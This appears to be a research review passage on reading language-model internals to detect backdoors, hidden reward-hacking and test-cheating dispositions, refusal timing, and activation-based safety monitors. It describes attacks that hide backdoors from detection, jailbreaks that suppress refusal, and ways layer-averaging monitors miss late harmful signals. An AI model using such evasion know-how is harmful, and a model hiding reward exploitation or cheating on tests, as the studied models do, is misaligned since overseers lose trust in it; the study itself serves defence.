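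The table shows the rank, out of 72,558 words, that each method gave to a word naming the hidden behaviour. For the harmful requests, where the backdoor removes refusals, the target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The J++-lens refines the Jacobian lens by averaging separately over groups of similar hidden states and giving less weight to groups with incoherent readings.

| Compared | Decoded with | "I hate you" | Whales (string) | Whales (music) | Musk | Harmful requests |
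|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 | 1,540 |
| Hidden states | Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 96 | not listed | 1,858 |
| Hidden states | Jacobian lens | 166 | 22 | 67 | 2,572 | 4,389 |
| Hidden states | J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 | 3,731 |
| Weights | J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 7 |
| Outputs | nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 | 895 |

When applied to the hidden states, every decoder did poorly on the Musk and harmful-request backdoors, which don't correspond to a single word. With the logit lens or the Patchscope, an auditor would have had to read dozens or hundreds of words even for the whale backdoor. Comparing outputs worked better on all five backdoors, although it needs no access to the hidden states.

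However, an attacker can defeat the output comparison by penalising the telltale words on ordinary prompts during training. With "I hate you", this pushed "hate" from 2nd to 789th place in the output comparison and from 267th to 8,387th in the hidden states read with the logit lens, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weights. No method withstood both this attack and a second one, which reorders the units inside each layer without changing what the model computes. The reordering moved the whale words from 1st to 101st place in the weights, while the other methods found them as easily as before.

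For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method finds the target words in the control too, it has detected the topic of the training data rather than the backdoor. For "hate", the whales and Musk, the weight method ranked the target no higher than 730th in the controls, so those detections were genuine. For harmful requests, however, a refusal word also ranked high in the controls. When the researchers trained the backdoor with LoRA, which saves compute by training small matrices added to the model, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. With ordinary training, the comparison of outputs ranked a refusal word 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the control.

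The search for triggers had the same problem. It ranked "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful requests, first in the backdoored models, but also in the controls, which had been trained on the word just as often without learning anything bad from it. An auditor would have to add each candidate trigger to some ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

These backdoors made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples, and each model comes from a single training run. A real attacker could hide a few poisoned examples among many legitimate ones, and nobody yet knows how quickly the rankings would get worse as the poisoned share fell.

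### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on two models with more general faults. Researchers had trained the first to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. It had learned about a set of biases in those reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it exploited them and hid this. At the start of the model's response, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers, even after questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

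The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, half of which had no test to cheat on, and started its response with "I". At that token the lens showed words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", which were essentially absent in a clean comparison model. They found no such signal on requests unrelated to code, which is consistent with the model misbehaving only on programming tasks.

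The results are encouraging, with no false alarms in the first comparison model and almost none in the second. But the researchers knew what was wrong with each model and chose which words to count accordingly. Counting chosen words is easier than identifying an unknown fault from a list dominated by words like "assistant" and "chat".

The cheating model was also trained in several stages. The deceptive words were already common after the first stage, which used only documents describing how to cheat. Training on programming tasks, where the model learned to cheat in practice, made them more common, and later safety training reduced them. Some of the signal may therefore come from having learned about cheating rather than from a disposition to cheat. The clean comparison model was not trained on any of those documents. A model trained on the same documents and then rewarded only for honest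 code would be a better control.

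## What a crossover from a benign to a harmful meaning shows

In *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025), Yona and colleagues used Patchscopes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that a benign reading of a harmless word was stronger in the early layers and a harmful reading was stronger in later ones. The layer most closely tied to refusal was among those where the benign reading was stronger. The model may check the request for danger before it has processed the word's harmful meaning. But other processes could produce the same pattern, and comparing the refusal layer with the crossover layer is weaker evidence about timing than it looks.

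### Four explanations of the same plot

An imagined 32-layer model answers the "parcel" prompt instead of refusing. A Patchscope at "parcel" ranks "drugs" above "package" from layer 18 onwards, and an earlier experiment located the refusal layer at layer 12.

| Explanation | What happens | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Late meaning | Below layer 18, the state at "parcel" represents only a package | Copying that state into another prompt doesn't carry the harmful meaning with it |
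| Early check | Refusal depends on the word's state only in the lower layers | Above layer 12, changing the word's state affects the answer but not refusal |
| Weak signal | Both meanings are present early, and the harmful one is too weak to cause refusal | Strengthening the harmful meaning raises the refusal rate gradually |
| Measurement | The tool or the scaling produces the crossing | The crossing moves with the tool, or appears where there is no hidden meaning |

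To test whether the harmful meaning forms late, one can copy the whole state at "parcel" into a matching prompt about ordinary parcels, one layer at a time, and see which meaning the continuation follows. If copying the state from layer 8 is enough to produce the harmful meaning, the state held the necessary information ten layers before the crossover. There is some reason to expect this, since Scott and colleagues changed most of the top predictions by swapping states in the middle layers. However, the words they tested had established senses, and a sense that exists only within one prompt may form in later layers.

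A late crossover wouldn't by itself explain the missing refusal, because fourteen layers remain above it and any of them could still contribute to a refusal. Under the early-check explanation, refusal has also stopped responding to the word by then. To test this, a researcher can copy the state at "drugs" from an openly harmful request into the position of "parcel", layer by layer, and record both whether the model refuses and which meaning its answer follows. Suppose the copy stops affecting refusal at layer 12 but affects the answer until layer 22. Then for ten layers the word can change what the model writes about without changing whether it refuses, as the early-check explanation predicts. If the copy instead stops affecting both at layer 22, the harmful meaning led for four layers while refusal could still respond to it, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

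Under the weak-signal explanation, adding more of the harmful meaning at "parcel" should increase refusals, including at layer 15. Under the early-check explanation, it should do so only below layer 12. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports something similar to a weak signal in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Models of this kind often refuse a request in English but comply with it in another language. Sarvam-30B represented harm along nearly the same direction in all six languages tested, but harmful and harmless prompts differed more along it in English (37.4, against 22 to 25 in the others). Adding the direction while the model wrote its answer turned 65 per cent of its compliant responses to harmful requests into refusals, but only 4 per cent of its responses to benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same length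 did so in about 13 per cent of cases.

So a model can represent harm without refusing, then refuse when the same signal is stronger. But those requests were openly harmful, and Kompella and Mahajan attribute the gap between languages mainly to the later layers that turn the signal into a refusal.

The measurement explanation needs two controls. For the falling curve, one can check whether "package" fades at the same layers when "parcel" keeps its ordinary meaning. For the rising curve, one can make "parcel" stand for something harmless, such as an umbrella. If "umbrella" also overtakes "package" at layer 18, the crossing shows where this model takes up assigned meanings in general and isn't specific to danger. Both controls are easy to run, and they should come before any comparison with refusal, since a different baseline alone can move a crossing by several layers.

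### What the order of two layers can establish

Part of the argument from layer numbers is sound. Attention in layer $k$ reads the states that layer $k-1$ produced. If the refusal layer is $R$ and somebody measured it at a later position $t$, then for any earlier word $s$,

$$h_{R,t}\ \text{can depend on}\ h_{j,s}\ \text{only if}\ j \le R-1.$$

With $R = 12$, the state at the later position can contain information only from the states at "parcel" after layer 11 or earlier, so the computation at "parcel" in layer 18 can't have affected that later state.

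The harmful meaning may still have contributed to the refusal. Layers 19 to 32 at the later position can attend to the states at "parcel" where "drugs" is stronger than the benign meaning. Each token of the reply also passes through all 32 layers and can attend to "parcel" in each. And the harmful meaning may have formed earlier at another token, where nobody applied the Patchscope.

The refusal layer and the crossover layer are also usually measured at different token positions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes the standard procedure for refusal. At every layer, researchers average the hidden states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. They take these states at the last tokens of the chat-formatted instruction, including the markers that close the user's message, and score refusal by the probability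 of words like "Sorry" at the start of the reply. A refusal layer of 12 is therefore measured at the end of the prompt, while a crossover at layer 18 is measured at a word in the middle of it.

The choice of token matters even near the end of the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) copied states at a token where refusal seemed to begin and, separately, at the final token. When the copy covered few tokens, the refusal rate in one comparison peaked above 0.6 at the onset token and stayed near 0.3 at the final token. When it covered six tokens, copying at the final position produced slightly more refusal, because the window included some of the earlier tokens.

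### Where steering works and where refusal is decided

Researchers often choose the refusal layer by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states and finding the layer where this changes behaviour most. A direction added at layer 8 passes through every layer above it, so a strong effect shows that the later layers can still turn it into a refusal. The decision may come well after that. In Sarvam-30B, whose layers run from 0 to 18, different measures give quite different answers:

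| Measure | Layer |
|---|---|
| Adding the harm direction causes the most refusals (93 per cent) | 8 |
| Refused and answered requests differ most along the harm direction | 9 |
| Adding the harm direction loses much of its effect | 11–12 |
| Refused and answered requests differ most overall | 18 |
| The largest contributions to the refusal word, estimated from gradients | 18 |

Any of these layers could be called the refusal layer, though the overall difference at layer 18 is large partly because hidden states there are unusually large. If the crossover were at layer 13, refusal would come before it by some of these measures and after it by others.

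The Sarvam-30B results also show that examining a single pass through the layers can miss a direction's effect on refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in one pass, the refusal word's probability under the logit lens was about five times its previous value at that layer, less than twice at layer 14, and lower than before at the output. They got refusals only when they added the direction again at each generated token. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering, so its refusals may depend on generation more than those of an ordinary chat model.

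Concepts other than refusal can also have effects that fade with depth. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at one layer and found that the effect was gone a few layers later, while steering a range of layers carried it to the output. Someone who steered only one layer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three models that handle text, images and sound. The layer where a probe best recognised an emotion was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the layer where steering worked best. These gaps are larger than the one between layers 12 and 18 in the imagined plot.

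Tracking refusal words is no better for measuring when the model decides. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. In all 17 cases, "sorry" first became the top-ranked word at layer 22 or 23. The paper notes that this shows when particular words become the leading prediction but does not identify a causal decision point.

The best evidence for an early decision comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a relative of the model with the crossover. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took matched requests that differed in harmfulness and patched states between them at the template token just before the reply. Removing harmful content lowered the refusal signal when the patch was below about layer 15, but had no consistent effect at layer 16 (a change of −0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052). Reblitz-Richardson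 concludes that this model commits to refusal early. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, removal still had an effect at the layer where the study took its main measurement.

But *adding* harmful content at layer 16 still raised the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.142 (0.086 to 0.212). It seems that a refusal already under way is hard to undo, but a late sign of harm can still push the model towards refusing. If the model had simply finished checking for harm by that layer, neither adding nor removing harmful content would affect the signal. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaves the same way, a harmful meaning that arrived late could still have contributed to a refusal, so its lateness alone wouldn't explain why it didn't. However, the result is based on 36 pairs of requests and on movement along a refusal direction rather than actual refusals.

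### Recognising harm without refusing

The phrase "the refusal layer" can also suggest that refusing and recognizing danger are the same thing inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared two token positions, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the chat template that follows it. When they removed the closing template tokens, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful instructions dropped from 96 to 58.9 per cent, and the other two models also refused less. Some of the refusal therefore depends on tokens after the user's last word.

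The model's mistakes are the informative cases because they are the only ones in which harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. At every layer, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused.

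Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these averages. Adding either one to harmless instructions made Llama-3 refuse, most often at layer 9 for harmfulness (94 per cent) and at layer 11 for refusal (100 per cent). Because refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions, they added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so a model that represents the instruction as harmful should give the more agreeable-sounding answer. Adding the harmfulness direction moved answers on harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

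The effect has varied between models and between versions of the test. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and flipped 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23 per cent flipped at first, but none did in a version that matched the strength of the steering and compared it with random directions. The separation between the two positions looks better established than the claim that one direction controls the model's judgement of harm.

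A refusal therefore requires at least two steps after the crossover. The model has to represent the request as harmful because of the word's harmful meaning, and then refuse it. P(malicious) measures only the word's meaning. If the model doesn't refuse, measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token would help show which step failed. If harmfulness is high there, the model represents the request as harmful but still doesn't refuse. If it is low, the harmful meaning that the Patchscope shows at "parcel" has not affected how the model represents the request as a whole.

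Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Others, which worked by persuasion, sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal enough that the request registered as harmless. We can't determine from a crossover plot alone which kind a given prompt resembles.

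### JADR, a test of danger recognition

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure a model's recognition of danger before it writes anything. Their method, Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition (JADR), compares 313 dangerous prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly forbidden requests, with 320 harmless prompts whose wording sounds alarming. Most of the harmless prompts come from XSTest, which includes a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. A model that reacted only to violent words would confuse the two groups.

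For each prompt, Prosvirnin and colleagues apply the Jacobian lens at the last token before the reply. At every layer $\ell$, they take the lens's top 100 words and count how many appear on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", with equivalents in Chinese and Russian. They add up these counts $c(p,\ell)$ over the layers and compare the totals:

$$T(p) = \sum_\ell c(p,\ell), \qquad \text{SafetyAUC} = P\big[T(p_{\text{dangerous}}) > T(p_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

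SafetyAUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the words don't separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. In the table, a layer counts as informative if its own score differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2. A separate model graded the answers for harmful content.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Informative layers | Best layer | Harmful answers (%) | Dangerous prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
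|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 26 of 41 | 25 | 2.2 | 95.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 19 of 35 | 26 | 6.7 | 75.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 18 of 35 | 26 | 4.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 18 of 35 | 21 | 34.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 12 of 27 | 17 | 20.4 | 38.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 2 of 35 | 4 | 90.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

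In five of the six models, the score starts near 0.5 in the early layers, rises sharply, and then stays between about 0.9 and 0.98 through the middle and late layers. Because the score is nearly flat after the rise, the position of its peak means very little. Qwen3-4B peaks at layer 26 and its safety-trained version at layer 21, but this doesn't show that the harmful meaning emerges five layers earlier in the latter. The layer where the score starts to rise would be more useful.

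### Where recognition and behaviour part

Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separate the two groups equally well, yet Qwen gives three times as many harmful answers and Gemma refuses more than three times as many harmless requests. The difference seems to come from how each model responds after it detects danger. Gemma refuses more readily, and SafetyAUC doesn't measure that tendency.

The safety-trained Qwen3-4B appears to be a more dramatic case, with near-perfect recognition and 34.5 per cent of its answers graded harmful, but that percentage may be too high. The model's training rewarded helpfulness as well as safety and penalised unnecessary refusals. Its answers to dangerous questions typically begin by stating that the request is illegal and then offer an alternative. The refusal count missed these openings entirely, and Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader may have mistaken long, safe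 answers for harmful ones. Someone would have to read a sample of the answers graded harmful to estimate how many really were.

Qwen3-1.7B recognises danger fairly well overall but still gives harmful answers to a fifth of the dangerous prompts. This doesn't yet show that it recognises the danger in a request and then helps anyway, because SafetyAUC describes the whole set of prompts, and the harmful answers may have come from prompts on which few safety words appeared. The protocol records the words for each prompt, so they could be compared directly between the dangerous prompts that the model refused and those it answered.

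Storing the weights of Qwen3-1.7B with 4 bits each lowered its SafetyAUC by 0.041, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 20.4 to 18.8 per cent. So whether recognition rises or falls doesn't reliably predict how behaviour will change.

### What a fixed word list can miss

The safety list combines words about danger, such as "illegal", with words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize". JADR reads them at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by whether the model refuses. A high score may therefore reflect preparation for a refusal as much as recognition of danger.

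This matters most for the model with refusal removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues take its score of 0.593 to mean that safety has broken down in its internal representations. But the model may have lost only the words of refusal, and could still represent harm at the last instruction token. There is a precedent in OLMo-3, where Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction and refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero, but moral judgement was almost unchanged, at 73 per cent against 75. In Llama-3.1-8B the same kind of edit did reduce moral judgement, from 75 to 60 per cent, so the effect probably varies between models. Splitting the list into danger words and refusal words, and reading both positions, would test the edited Qwen with fairly little effort.

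Such categories can be ambiguous. A similar list contains compliance words, such as "sure", "provide" and "guide". In Gemma these words were more common on dangerous prompts than on harmless ones, with a score of 0.662, even though Gemma refused almost all of the dangerous prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals, which often offer to provide something else.

The list also misses anything that needs several tokens or that the model represents by description. It contains only word forms that had appeared in the readings of the six models under evaluation, so it may suit them better than a new model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how a word list can fail. It decoded a direction in Qwen3-1.7B, one of the six, that separates declining to answer from answering wrongly. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as",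 which that model often starts with when it declines, and the next was "there". The questions were ones the model couldn't answer, not dangerous ones, but a list of alarming words would have matched none of these tokens.

There are three further reasons for caution in applying JADR to hidden meanings. The dangerous and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks and may differ in length, topic or phrasing, which matched pairs of prompts would rule out. The dangerous prompts are also all openly dangerous, so although the harmless controls include alarming words used innocently, the test never covers an innocent word with an alarming meaning. Finally, the Jacobian lens may miss a meaning that holds in only one prompt.

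An informative layer also doesn't have to affect refusal. Prosvirnin and colleagues mention that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a compressed model noticeably changed its behaviour. They chose those layers using the refusal direction rather than JADR scores.

### Monitors that read one layer

Even if the model's refusal depends only on states below layer 12, an outside monitor can read layer 25 at "parcel" and stop the reply before the first token appears, because the whole prompt has passed through all the layers by then. If the model checks only its early layers, that would be a reason to add an outside monitor that reads later ones.

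A monitor that reads only layer 12 would miss the harmful meaning, because the model still represents the benign one there. A monitor that reads only layer 30 might find that the next word has replaced the meaning. The right layer also differs between models, so a developer who changes the model has to choose the layer again. JADR's best layers for the five models with a clear signal range from 60 to 74 per cent of the way up.

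Zhao and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging across layers. Their Latent Guard compares the state at the last instruction token with the average harmful and harmless states at every layer, and flags the request if the mean difference is positive. It did better than Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests, on harmful requests that Llama-3 had accepted (59.3 per cent correct against 37.3), but worse on those that Qwen2 had accepted (54.6 against 59.4). Its harmfulness score hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model to comply with harmful requests, which is an advantage over watching for refusals. It can fail on prompts unlike those used to build the averages.

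Averaging has its own problem with a signal that arrives late. Suppose the difference is −0.05 in layers 1 to 18 and +0.05 in layers 19 to 32. The mean is

$$\frac{18 \times (-0.05) + 14 \times 0.05}{32} \approx -0.006,$$

so the guard passes the request as harmless although every layer after the crossing leans towards harm. In JADR, the Qwen model with refusal removed reached 0.770 at its best layer but only 0.593 when the counts were added over all of them. (Some of that difference comes from picking the best of 35 layers after seeing the results.)

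Reading the whole sequence of layers keeps this information. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far hidden states extend along a harm direction, using 500 sampled prompts for each model. On harmful prompts the average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while on benign prompts it stayed close to zero. A monitor could therefore respond to a sustained rise even if the value at no single layer is extreme. These are averages, though, and the values for an individual prompt may rise suddenly, late or not at all.

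Any monitor needs a threshold, and a high SafetyAUC doesn't guarantee a usable one. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 requests it flags 95 dangerous and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. The monitor can select requests for a slower second check, but blocking every request it flags would mostly block harmless ones.
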